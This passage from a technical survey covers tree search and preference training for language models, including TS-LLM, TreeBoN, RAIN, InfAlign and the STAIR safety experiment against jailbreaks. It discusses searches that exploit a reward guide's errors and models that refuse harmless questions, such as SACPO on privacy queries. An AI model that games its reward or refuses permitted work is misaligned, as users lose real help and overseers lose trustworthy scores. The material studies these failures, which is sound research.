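Ding and colleagues highlight a score of 2.19 for Llama3-8B's summaries when their method used a GPT-2 pair as guide. The model scored 1.89 with the beam search of Zhou and colleagues and 1.57 without any search. The scores came from a reward model that Ding's team had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on human comparisons of summaries. The team describes the gain over beam search as a 15.9% improvement, but the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so percentages of its scores mean little. Under the preference formula for reward models,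 the 0.30 lead over beam search corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, and the 0.62 lead over no search corresponds to winning about 65%.

Most of this depended on passing the best score up the tree. Using the average score instead lowered Llama3-8B's summary score from 2.18 to 1.46. Removing the entropy factor lowered it only to 2.12, although it made more difference on some other tests. The team also trained five of the large models directly with DPO on the sentiment task. DPO scored higher on four of them, by 0.04 to 0.36 points, and it adds no computation when generating each answer.

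### Pruning best-of-n early

Best-of-n uses most of its computation on answers it discards. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward to discard them sooner. In the standard setting, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the first quarter of each of 128 answers. The program keeps the best 32, and the model continues each in four ways to make 128 again. These steps repeat until the answers are complete, and an ordinary reward model then picks the final answer. This generates the same amount of text as best-of-128.

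The guide here is a DPO-tuned model the same size as the model it steers, so the method saves computation without relying on a weaker supervisor. GPT-4 compared the method's results with those of best-of-128 at equal compute. The table gives win rates for two guides, one from the RLHFlow project and one from Salesforce, on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and questions for a science tutor (TutorEval). The standard error is just under 3 points.

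| Maximum length in tokens | AlpacaFarm, RLHFlow guide | AlpacaFarm, Salesforce guide | TutorEval, RLHFlow guide | TutorEval, Salesforce guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 192 | 63.6% | 63.7% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| 384 | 62.2% | 62.5% | 53.7% | 65.1% |
| 576 | 58.2% | 60.6% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| 768 | 51.3% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 55.9% |

The advantage shrinks as answers get longer, and at 768 tokens the RLHFlow guide gives no measurable benefit. But at a limit of 384 tokens, a tree with 8 starting answers won 54.5% of comparisons with best-of-128, so it was at least roughly as good with a sixteenth of the computation.

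The ablations support the case for implicit rewards on unfinished text. When the ordinary reward model did the pruning, the win rate stayed between 50% and 53% at every length. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they replaced their value model with a reward model. When Qiu and colleagues scored partial answers by the tuned model's log-probability without subtracting the untuned model's, the win rate fell from 62% to 22%. Log-probability alone mostly favours common phrasing. Their default score also gives more weight to early tokens, but this made only half a point of difference at 384 tokens.

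### Using the model's own judgement

In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a language model searches over its own replies and evaluates them itself, without a tuned guide. The experiments mainly used LLaMA models that had received no alignment training. The model generates several short continuations, and the program follows the most promising one, balancing value and exploration as MCTS does. The program then prompts the model to judge whether the text so far is harmless, which scores +1, or harmful, which scores −1. Because models often choose option A or option B regardless of content, the program prompts twice with the labels swapped and averages the scores.

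The program then updates the values along the path, rewinds to where it started, and searches again. It also makes a smaller update to alternatives with a similar meaning, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a separate small model. For example, if "To rob a bank" scores −1, the value of "For robbing" falls too, even though the program has not explored it. Once the search has found acceptable text, the program chooses the next continuation according to the visit counts and continues from there.

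On prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness, the search raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless replies from 82% to 97% without reducing its share of helpful ones. The helpfulness result matters as much as the harmlessness result, because a model can become harmless by refusing everything. GPT-4 and human raters both evaluated the method, so the evaluation did not rely on the model's own judgement. The experiment suggests that an untuned model can recognise many harmful replies that it would otherwise write.

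Asking a model to judge every step is slow, so Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, added a narrow second channel alongside the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The channel predicts the final reward at each token with almost no extra computation. To train it, they had the model write five answers to each prompt and used an outside reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the best and the worst. The channel learned to give the best answer a higher average score over its tokens than the worst, so the "self-reward" is learned from ArmoRM's preferences.

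The shallow search tries two continuations of 10 tokens, extends each in two ways, and commits to the first step that leads to the best prediction. With the original model's weights frozen, answers found by search beat greedy decoding in 79.7% of comparisons on three sets of general instructions. Training the model with DPO on the same preference pairs gave 82.6% without search, and combining the two gave 89.4%. Training and search complemented each other, as in the sentiment experiments with PPO-MCTS.

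### Errors in the guide

Ding and colleagues offer a theoretical reply to the objection that a search will exploit its guide's errors. Suppose the small tuned model's probabilities are proportional to some power of those of an ideally tuned large model, and the same holds for the two untuned models. The small pair then ranks all answers exactly as the ideal reward would. But these assumptions come close to assuming the conclusion, because they require GPT-2's probabilities to have this relation to a far larger model's for every possible text. Ding and colleagues allow for deviations and note that small ones would not change the ranking. But a search through many candidates tends to find the cases where the deviation is large.

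Several of the experiments could not have detected such errors. In the review and summary tests, the judge had also labelled the data used to tune the guide, so a guide that had learned the judge's mistakes would still have scored well. The summary judges agreed with human choices only 74% of the time for Zhou and colleagues and 72% for Ding and colleagues. These tests show that a small model can pass a preference on to one about 65 times its size, but not that people would agree with the result. The 79.7% figure from Zhang and colleagues has the same problem, since ArmoRM both labelled the training pairs and judged the comparisons.

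Tests with outside judges gave more mixed results. The AlpacaEval results show that a much weaker pair can help, probably because the guide only has to choose between texts that the strong model wrote. Ding and colleagues tested instruction-following with two reward models that were not used to train the guide. With a 1-billion-parameter guide, their method scored highest on six of eight large models under each judge. With a guide half that size, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 1.45 to 1.14 under one judge. Search raised the untuned Llama3-8B from −0.68 to −0.10, still below the 0.64 that the 1-billion-parameter guide scored on its own.

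The search method also affects how much damage a guide does, though no one has explained why. Llama-2-7B-chat's summaries scored 2.14 without search. With the GPT-2 pair as guide, best-of-16 lowered the score to 1.81 and beam search to 1.33, while MCTS raised it to 2.78. Ding and colleagues argue that beam search commits too early to openings that look good. This does not explain the loss from best-of-16, which compares only finished answers.

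A larger guide does not remove the problem. Qiu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow guide instead of the ordinary reward model to choose the winner in best-of-128. Its choices won 65% of comparisons at 192 tokens but 39% at 768. TreeBoN limits the problem by using the reward model for the final choice, but the guide learned from that reward model's labels, so the two may share some errors. Zhang and colleagues found that considering more continuations at each step could make answers worse, even by ArmoRM's scores, which they attribute to noise in the token-level predictions.

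When a model judges its own writing, gaps in its knowledge can affect both the writing and the judging, so a model that states a misconception is also likely to approve it. Li and colleagues also tried their method on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the truthfulness of LLaMA-2-chat 13B improved by 5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the gain in harmlessness for the untuned LLaMA 30B, because LLaMA-2-chat had already received alignment training and had less room to improve.

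## Training a model on the results of its own tree search

The searches described so far leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer pays for them again with every answer. AlphaZero avoids this by training its network on what the search found, a loop that Anthony and colleagues, who used it for Hex, named expert iteration. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, brought the loop to language models with a system called TS-LLM. Each round has three steps:

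1. The program runs a tree search on the training prompts, guided by the current policy and value model, and saves the finished answers.
2. The team fine-tunes the policy to imitate the best of these answers.
3. The team retrains the value model on good and bad answers alike, using the reward that each one earned.

Retraining the value model corresponds to AlphaZero's training on the game result z. When the reward comes from an answer key, as in mathematics, each round corrects the value model against known answers. Alignment uses a reward model instead, and repeated rounds of retraining the value model do not correct the reward model's mistakes.

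The obvious alternative is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which doesn't use a tree. The model writes many answers to each training prompt, and the developer keeps only the correct or highest-scoring ones and trains the model on them. This amounts to best-of-n followed by distillation. The added complexity of tree search is justified only if it works better than this simpler method.

### Trees of tokens and trees of sentences

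In a token-level tree, each branch is one token. TS-LLM uses such a tree for alignment, with up to 50 candidate tokens at each node and a maximum depth of 64. In a sentence-level tree, each branch is a sentence or a reasoning step. The program samples a few candidates at each node (6 for school mathematics, 20 for a number puzzle), drops duplicates and never adds more. A sentence-level tree is much shallower, but the search cannot reach a step that the policy did not sample.

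To train the value model for the alignment task, Feng and colleagues generated 50 answers to each training prompt with the fine-tuned policy and scored them with a reward model. They also tested whether a prompted model could replace the value model. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B solved 64.8% of problems when the learned value model guided its search. It solved 21.0% when a prompted GPT-3.5 judged the steps instead, and 9.2% with a prompted LLaMA model.

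The team compared five search methods. BFS-V is a beam search that keeps the partial answers with the highest values, and DFS-V follows the highest-valued branch and backtracks. Classic MCTS backs up results only from finished answers. MCTS-α, AlphaZero's version, works much like PPO-MCTS and commits to one branch after a few simulations. MCTS-Rollout also uses the value model's estimates, but it starts every simulation at the prompt and stops when it has enough finished answers or runs out of budget. When generating a single answer, BFS-V, DFS-V and classic MCTS all take the highest-valued branch at every step.

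### The alignment task

The policy was GPT-2 small (125 million parameters), fine-tuned on instructions. The team used an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project, 30,000 synthetic prompts for training and 3,000 for testing. The table gives the score of the best answer found, averaged over test prompts. A policy pass is one run of the language model to get next-token probabilities.

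| Method | Answers per prompt | Best reward | Policy passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.39 | 58 |
| Sampling | 1 | −0.16 | 58 |
| Sampling | 10 | 1.59 | 600 |
| Sampling | 20 | 1.97 | 1,200 |
| Sampling | 50 | 2.41 | 2,900 |
| BFS-V | 1 | −1.30 | 62 |
| BFS-V | 50 | −0.81 | 3,100 |
| DFS-V | 50 | −0.86 | 86 |
| Classic MCTS | 10 | 0.16 | 600 |
| Classic MCTS | 50 | 0.98 | 2,800 |
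| MCTS-α | 1 | 2.22 | 186 |
| MCTS-α, randomised | 10 | 3.05 | 1,600 |
| MCTS-α, randomised | 20 | 3.31 | 3,100 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 1 | 1.93 | 800 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 50 | 2.75 | 1,300 |

A single MCTS-α answer scored higher than the best of 20 samples. Following the value model greedily did worse than not searching at all, and one greedy reply to a question about careers was an ungrammatical string of job-related phrases. This greedy method picked tokens by value and ignored their probability under the policy, as did the version of PPO-MCTS without a tree.

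The budgets in the table understate the compute that tree search needs, because they appear to leave out the value model. BFS-V needs a value for every candidate token, yet its count is only about one pass per token written. In a separate timing test on a node with 50 candidate tokens, the policy took 0.067 seconds and the value model 2.02 seconds. At that ratio, the 186 passes of MCTS-α would take as long as about 5,800 policy passes, twice as long as best-of-50. Sharing one network between policy and value cut the value model's time to 0.074 seconds, which would restore most of tree search's advantage.

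The same reward model labelled the value model's training data and scored the test answers, and no person or independent model judged those answers. The scores therefore show that the search finds text this reward model rates highly, but people might not prefer it.

### What one round of training added

Feng and colleagues then trained the policy on the search results for one round. For alignment, MCTS-α generated 10 answers per training prompt, and the policy learned to imitate the top 5. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search produced 78,700 distinct solutions, 73% of them correct. They trained the policy on the correct solutions and the original examples.

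| Policy | Decoding | Alignment reward | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Greedy | 0.39 | 41.4% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Greedy | 1.16 | 47.5% |
| Distilled from tree search | Greedy | 1.87 | 47.9% |
| PPO | Greedy | 2.53 | not tested |
| Original | MCTS-α, original value model | 2.22 | 51.9% |
| Original | MCTS-α, retrained value model | 2.48 | 53.2% |
| Distilled from tree search | MCTS-α, original value model | 2.53 | 54.1% |
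| Distilled from tree search | MCTS-α, retrained value model | 2.67 | 56.5% |

The distilled model kept about 80% of the search's gain in alignment reward and 60% of its gain in mathematics, while using only as much compute as ordinary decoding. Retraining the policy and retraining the value model each helped, and the two gains were additive.

The distilled policy had mixed results against rejection sampling. On GSM8K it led by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error for a test with 1,300 problems. Its lead in alignment was large, but the paper describes the baseline once as the best 5 of 10 samples and once as the best 5 of 50. If the baseline used 10 samples, much of the lead may come from extra computation.

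PPO clearly beat the distilled policy and, without any search, came within 0.14 of the full system. The team gave PPO 20 answers per prompt to match the search's token use, but PPO also updated the policy many times, while TS-LLM updated it once. AlphaZero became strong by repeating the loop of search and training, which this experiment ran only once.

The distilled policy also learns nothing from the branches that the search rejected. *TSLM* (2026) describes a model trained on complete search trees, including failed branches, with special tokens marking where the text forks. The model solved 100% of its Game of 24 problems, compared with 17% for a model trained on sequential reasoning. Other teams turn the branches into preference pairs of better and worse steps, or run the tree search during reinforcement learning with checked answers.

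### Mathematics and planning at equal token budgets

Tree searches generate several times as much text as a single answer, so Feng and colleagues also compared them with ordinary sampling at a similar number of tokens, using a learned scorer to choose among the sampled answers. In PrOntoQA, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In the chess endgames, it played against a weakened Stockfish.

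| Task | One greedy answer | Best single tree search (tokens) | Sampling with a learned scorer (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 41.4% | 52.5% (485) | 52.3% (500) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 71.3% (670) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8% | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% | 98.8% (615) | 73.8% (782) |

On GSM8K, tree search gave no improvement over sampling with a good scorer, and it did worse when time was taken into account. Ten samples reached about 57% accuracy in 0.37 seconds per problem, while MCTS-α, a tree search method, reached 51.9% in 0.41 seconds.

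Tree search helped a great deal on the other tasks at these budgets. In the Game of 24, a bad first step can make the puzzle unsolvable, and discarding it early avoids generating the rest of the answer. But sampling overtook the tree as it was given more answers, reaching 78.5% with 50 and 84.3% with 100, while MCTS-Rollout levelled off at 73.5%. The fixed set of candidate steps is one likely cause of the plateau, since widening the tree from 6 candidates per node to 50 raised MCTS-α from 41.6% to 74.5%.

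### Tree search as regularised optimisation

TS-LLM imitates whole answers, whereas AlphaZero trains on the share of visits that each move received. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what those visit shares represent. AlphaZero selects branches by the same rule as PPO-MCTS, in which the exploration bonus grows with p(a), the policy's probability for the action. Let n(a) be the action's number of visits, N the total and A the number of available actions, and define the action's visit share as v(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N). The rule then amounts to taking the action with the highest value of

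Q(a) + λ · p(a)/v(a), where λ = c · √N / (A + N).

That expression is the derivative, with respect to v(a), of

average Q under v − λ × (KL divergence of p from v).

So every simulation adds a visit where it would raise this quantity fastest, and the visit shares move towards the values that maximise it. The objective closely resembles the RLHF objective, with Q in place of the reward and λ in place of β. For large N, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Running more simulations therefore has the same kind of effect as lowering β, making the result depend more on the estimated values and less on the original policy.

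The one structural difference is that AlphaZero's rule measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The exact maximum is

v(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the shares sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and values 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives the better token 65%, and the exponential formula for the RLHF optimum gives practically the same. At λ = 0.1, however, the worse token keeps 7.8% here and only 0.02% under the exponential formula. AlphaZero's version is slower to rule out an action that looks bad.

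### Why visit counts fail with a large vocabulary

Grill and colleagues proved that if the exact solution stays fixed during the search, each action's share of visits differs from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. With 50 simulations, the limit is 0.25 for the 18 actions of an Atari game and 0.9996 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The second limit guarantees almost nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

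A search with 50 simulations can visit at most 50 of those tokens, and usually visits far fewer. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 and another token has probability 0.001 and the same Q, the selection rule first tries the rarer token after about 900 simulations, whatever the value of c. Until then its count is zero, the same as for every nonsensical token. Counts also change only in whole steps, and they lag behind the evidence. When the search finds an excellent continuation late, Q changes at once but the share of visits hardly changes. A policy trained on such counts mostly learns to repeat the choices it already preferred.

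Grill's team tested the exact formula in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns the rules of its environment. On the game Ms Pacman, the formula did much better than visit counts with 5 simulations per move, but only slightly better with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the formula as the training target. These experiments involved at most a few dozen actions, so the problem would be far more severe for language models.

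A family of methods named after the Gumbel distribution also replaces the visit counts. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the program samples a small set of actions at the root, repeatedly drops the worse half, and builds the training target from Q values, with the value network estimating the values of actions it never visited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this construction comes with a proof of policy improvement, which is unusual for an MCTS variant. But Oren and colleagues warn that the target can put a lot of probability on unvisited actions, so their method trains on the full target but takes only actions that the search has tried.

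### A second model in place of the tree

Another option is to train a language model to output the exact solution directly. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) provided a basis for this by showing that DPO can assign credit to single tokens, and that searching for high reward is then equivalent to searching for text to which the DPO model assigns high probability. A simple beam search of this kind improved on the DPO model's ordinary output.

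In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) add a second language model to the DPO model instead of building a search tree and counting visits. Rearranging Grill's formula gives Q(a) = α − λ · p(a)/v(a), so the ratio between the two models' probabilities encodes the value of each token, up to a constant. The team uses this relation to train the second model on human preference pairs. At each point in a pair, the loss also includes an alternative token sampled from the second model, which substitutes for the branches of a tree. The second model then writes new answers, the best-separated pairs join the DPO model's training data, and the process repeats.

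On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a base model of 2.8 billion parameters, the second model scored 69.1% for agreement with the replies people chose. The best competing DPO variant scored 67.3%, and DPO scored 59.4%. After one round, GPT-4 rated the two models no better than existing methods, so the advantage came from repeating the process.

Chen and colleagues report that their implicit method scored 53.2% on the GSM8K maths problems, against 51.9% for MCTS-α in TS-LLM. However, their method had five rounds of training, while the TS-LLM score comes from before any training on its search results. After one round, TS-LLM reached 56.5%. The evidence for the implicit method is better on MATH, a harder set of problems, where a 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.1% with greedy decoding, 36.0% with MCTS-α and 39.8% with the implicit method.

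The claimed equivalence to AlphaZero holds only in the limit of many simulations and a perfectly trained second model. It also covers only how probabilities are derived from Q values, and the Q values themselves differ. Chen's Q assumes that the DPO model writes the rest of the answer. AlphaZero's Q values come from deeper in a tree where the search has already improved the later moves, a form of look-ahead that the second model lacks.

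### Training a policy for the search it will meet

Distillation is meant for a model that will answer without search. If the developer plans to keep searching, a different policy may be best. For example, under best-of-4, a model that writes three poor answers and one superb answer beats a model that writes four decent ones. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to maximise its win rate after search, with the usual KL penalty.

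A first theorem shows that, for any such procedure, ordinary RLHF finds the best policy if the developer replaces the reward with a suitable transformed one. This holds because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. A second theorem shows that an answer's transformed reward is the rate at which the win rate after the search would rise if the policy gave that answer slightly more probability. This rate depends on the policy, which depends on the transformed reward, so the two must be solved for together. Doing so exactly for a real language model would take far too much computation.

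The practical method first converts each score into a percentile u, the proportion of 100 reference answers to the same prompt that the answer beats. It then applies a function to u and uses the result as the reward for PPO. For best-of-4, the method uses e^(10u), so moving an answer from the 90th to the 100th percentile adds about 55 times as much reward as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. This suits best-of-4 because it keeps only the top answer. For an attacker who asks repeatedly until one reply is harmful, the method uses −e^(−10u), which puts nearly all the weight on the worst replies.

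The team trained PaLM 2 models and compared them with PPO on the untransformed reward and with three methods designed to maximise the ordinary win rate. With best-of-4 sampling, win rates against the reference model were up to 3% higher than the best competitor's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. When the worst of four replies counted, the gain in harmlessness was up to 5%. The best-of-n advantage was larger with 32 samples. Converting scores to percentiles, with no further transformation, also improved ordinary win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness.

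The theorem covers tree search in principle, but Balashankar and colleagues worked out usable rewards only for picking the best or worst of n answers, which depends only on how the finished answers are ranked. Converting rewards to percentiles doesn't change that ranking, so an answer that the reward model overrates stays overrated, and e^(10u) gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, where overrated answers collect. A larger model judged the results, which guards against errors specific to the smaller reward model. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference datasets, so it may share any errors that come from the data.

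## Tree search for safety training: the STAIR experiment

TS-LLM's alignment test used the same reward model to label the training data and score the results. Safety training allows a stricter test, because an outside judge can check whether a model helped with a harmful request. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) ran three rounds of tree search and training on two small chat models, then compared them with models trained by SFT on the same pool of prompts.

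Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests immediately. Such refusals often fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer despite the training. STAIR trains the model to reason about the risks of a request before answering.

### Searching over reasoning steps

STAIR begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GPT-4o answered 20,000 prompts, half harmful requests and half ordinary instructions, each with a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The team removed unsafe or badly formatted answers and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The format lets a program detect where each step ends.

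The model then generates its own training data through Safety-Informed MCTS. Each branch of the tree is a reasoning step, and the program samples four candidates at a time. There is no value model, so the program evaluates steps with rollouts. In each round, it runs 200 simulations per prompt on about 10,000 prompts, producing roughly 2 million finished answers.

The model in STAIR rates its own finished answers, an approach called self-rewarding, so STAIR has no separate reward model either. The model reasons about each answer, rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5, and labels it safe or unsafe. STAIR then converts both judgements to scores from −1 to 1.

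After the search, the program pairs steps that continue the same partial answer. It keeps a pair if the better step's value is high enough and exceeds the other's by a large enough margin. The team trains the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeats the search and training with the updated model and new prompts.

Finally, the team trains a process reward model (PRM) on 70,000 pairs from the same trees. The PRM can guide best-of-n or beam search when the finished model answers a user.

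### Deriving the reward

The search needs one number for each answer, but safety training has two goals. Let H be the helpfulness score and S the safety score, with S positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for the combined reward R:

1. Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
2. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one, because detailed help with a harmful request does more damage.
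3. At some fixed safety score C₁, differences in R equal differences in H. At some fixed helpfulness score C₂, differences in R equal differences in S. The search then works like ordinary MCTS when only one goal is at stake.

They also assume that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, so ∂R/∂H = F(S) for some function F. Integrating over H gives

R = F(S) · H + G(S),

where G depends only on S. The second requirement means that F(S) has the same sign as S. The third means that F(C₁) = 1, and that when H = C₂, the reward equals S plus a constant c:

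F(S) · C₂ + G(S) = S + c.

Solving for G(S) and substituting it into the first equation gives

R = F(S) · (H − C₂) + S + c.

The simplest choice with the right sign is F(S) = S, which makes C₁ = 1. With C₂ = −1 and c = 0, the reward becomes

R = S · (H + 1) + S = S · H + 2S.

This equals S · (H + 2). Since H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, R has the same sign as S, which satisfies the first requirement. Other formulas would also work, since any negative C₂ meets all three requirements.

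The table compares this reward with a plain sum of the two scores.

| Final answer | S | H | S·H + 2S | S + H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and very helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Safe refusal, rated unhelpful | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The plain sum gives a refusal and a detailed harmful answer the same reward. *VisuoAlign* (2025), which uses tree search to build safety data for models that read images, adds safety and task scores with adjustable weights. Enough weight on safety would give the refusal a higher reward, but a weighted sum still rewards a harmful answer for being detailed.

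Suppose that after one step, nine of ten completions are refusals and one is harmful and detailed, while after another step, five are refusals and five are harmful and detailed. The first step has an average reward of 0.6 and the second has −1, so the first is preferred in a training pair.

Because the model labels answers only as safe or unsafe, a wrong label has a large effect. If it labels a very helpful answer to a harmless question as unsafe, the reward drops from 3 to −3, so a needless refusal scores higher.

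### DPO on whole answers and on single steps

DPO, the training method behind the implicit reward, needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by substituting the implicit reward into the usual preference formula. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β · log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β · log(p(l)/p₀(l))).

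Each update makes w more likely and l less likely. Its size is proportional to σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w), so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and this factor is 0.5. Once w's implicit reward is 3 higher than l's, the factor is below 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

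The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls more. STAIR adds a small SFT term to the loss to preserve the reasoning format.

Step-level DPO uses the same loss, but w and l are alternative next steps that follow the same prompt and earlier steps. Training on whole answers favours every step in the preferred answer, including the weaker ones. A pair of alternative steps shows more precisely where the two answers diverged in quality.

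*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had already used MCTS to produce step-level preferences for mathematics and science questions. Each preference pair consisted of the steps with the highest and lowest Q at a given depth of the tree. On GSM8K, training on these pairs improved their Mistral-7B model from 75.9% to 80.7%, while DPO on whole answers reached 79.7% with similar compute. On the harder MATH problems, the step-level version scored 32.2%, slightly below the 32.9% for whole-answer DPO. It led by 11.7 points on a set of commonsense questions but by only about 1 point on two sets of science questions.

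### Results

The main safety test was StrongReject, in which GPT-4o grades answers to harmful requests. A score of 1 is best, and the scores reported below are averaged over two kinds of jailbreak prompt. WildChat measures how often a model refuses highly toxic prompts taken from real conversations. AlpacaEval again measures the win rate against GPT-4. All results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | StrongReject | WildChat refusals | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
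| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 85.6% | 25.6% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 50.7% | 72.0% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 84.2% | 15.3% |
| Self-rewarding without reasoning steps | 0.46 | 49.8% | 88.1% | 26.4% |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 86.5% | 20.4% |
| STAIR, SFT stage | 0.65 | 50.7% | 86.1% | 31.2% |
| STAIR, one search round | 0.70 | 58.0% | 86.8% | 34.5% |
| STAIR, two search rounds | 0.80 | 69.0% | 87.3% | 36.2% |
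| STAIR, three search rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 87.6% | 38.7% |

Ordinary SFT made the model slightly safer but much less helpful, while STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness. The strongest competitor was SACPO, a version of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. SACPO beat STAIR's first search round on StrongReject, but its score on a test of privacy judgement fell from 0.42 to 0.05, partly because the model refused harmless questions about privacy.

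Beam search with the PRM raised STAIR's StrongReject score to 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5's, and best-of-n gave a similar improvement. In other experiments, deeper search with a PRM has sometimes made answers worse.

On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 after the SFT stage and to 0.85 after three search rounds. Both models gained 0.47 in total, but the search rounds accounted for about half of that gain for Llama and about a quarter for Qwen.

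### Imitating the best answers did not help

The team also trained Llama in several other ways, starting from the SFT stage. The three variants trained on first-round data used the same search trees and the same number of training examples.

| Training after the SFT stage | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| SFT on whole answers, first round | 0.62 | 28.1% |
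| DPO on whole answers, first round | 0.67 | 32.9% |
| Step-level DPO, first round | 0.70 | 34.5% |
| Step-level DPO, first-round data used three times | 0.67 | 37.3% |
| Step-level DPO, all prompts in one round | 0.73 | 37.0% |
| Step-level DPO, three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |

Imitating whole answers chosen from the trees made the model slightly worse on both tests. The team reports no error estimates, so the drop of 0.03 on StrongReject may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. DPO on whole answers barely improved safety, while step-level DPO improved it by 0.04. The trees therefore contained useful information that imitation did not capture.

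A likely reason is that the model had written all of these answers itself. If it already answers a prompt well most of the time, imitating its best answer changes little. DPO also uses the rejected text, so it can train the model to avoid the mistakes in it. Imitation did work in TS-LLM, perhaps because the search found answers with much higher rewards than the model's usual ones.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *STAR-S*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own safety reasoning, without tree search. Its average score on six jailbreak tests rose from 21.9% to 93.6% after two rounds. But the model wrote its training answers with safety rules in the prompt, and an outside classifier filtered those answers. The rules alone, without fine-tuning, raised the model's score to 84.4%. Imitation worked here because the rules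 and the filter made the examples much better than the model's normal output.

Most of STAIR's gain from search came in the later rounds, which were also the first to include jailbreak prompts in training. The new prompts explain only part of the improvement, because searching all the prompts in a single round gave 0.73, compared with 0.88 from three rounds. Repeating the search with an improved model also appears to help, as it did for AlphaZero.

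These comparisons do not show whether MCTS itself is necessary, because all of the variants in the table used data from the tree search. A simpler program could instead sample a few next steps, complete each one several times, and build preference pairs from the average rewards.

### What the baselines lacked

The difference between 0.47 for SFT and 0.88 for STAIR overstates the benefit of search. The baseline models trained on ordinary conversational answers without reasoning steps, and their examples for harmful requests were short refusals written by GPT-4o. STAIR's own SFT stage used less than half as many examples, yet it reached 0.65 and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 31.2%. The SFT baseline's win rate therefore fell to 9.2% mainly because of its training examples, not because it learned by imitation.

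The fairest comparison within the experiment is between the StrongReject scores after the SFT stage (0.65) and after the search rounds (0.88). This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of search, because the experiment had no control run that continued SFT with GPT-4o's reasoning on the jailbreak prompts from later rounds. GPT-4o also graded the StrongReject responses, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both the training examples and the scores.

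The team tested another form of SFT with reasoning, Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies. They reproduced it on a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, and the model's average score on the same two kinds of jailbreak prompt rose from 0.33 to 0.58. This model started with a lower score than STAIR's, so the final scores are not directly comparable.

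Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, got better results than STAIR by using imitation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80,000 examples that check an intended answer for safety before giving a final reply. Three automatic judges gave the model average safety scores of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.96 across a range of jailbreak tests, compared with 0.82, 0.89 and 0.95 for STAIR. The comparison is uneven because models with 70 billion parameters or more wrote the training examples, and some kinds of jailbreak appeared in both training and testing. Still, it shows that a model can reach STAIR's level of safety without tree search.

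### Self-grading and needless refusals

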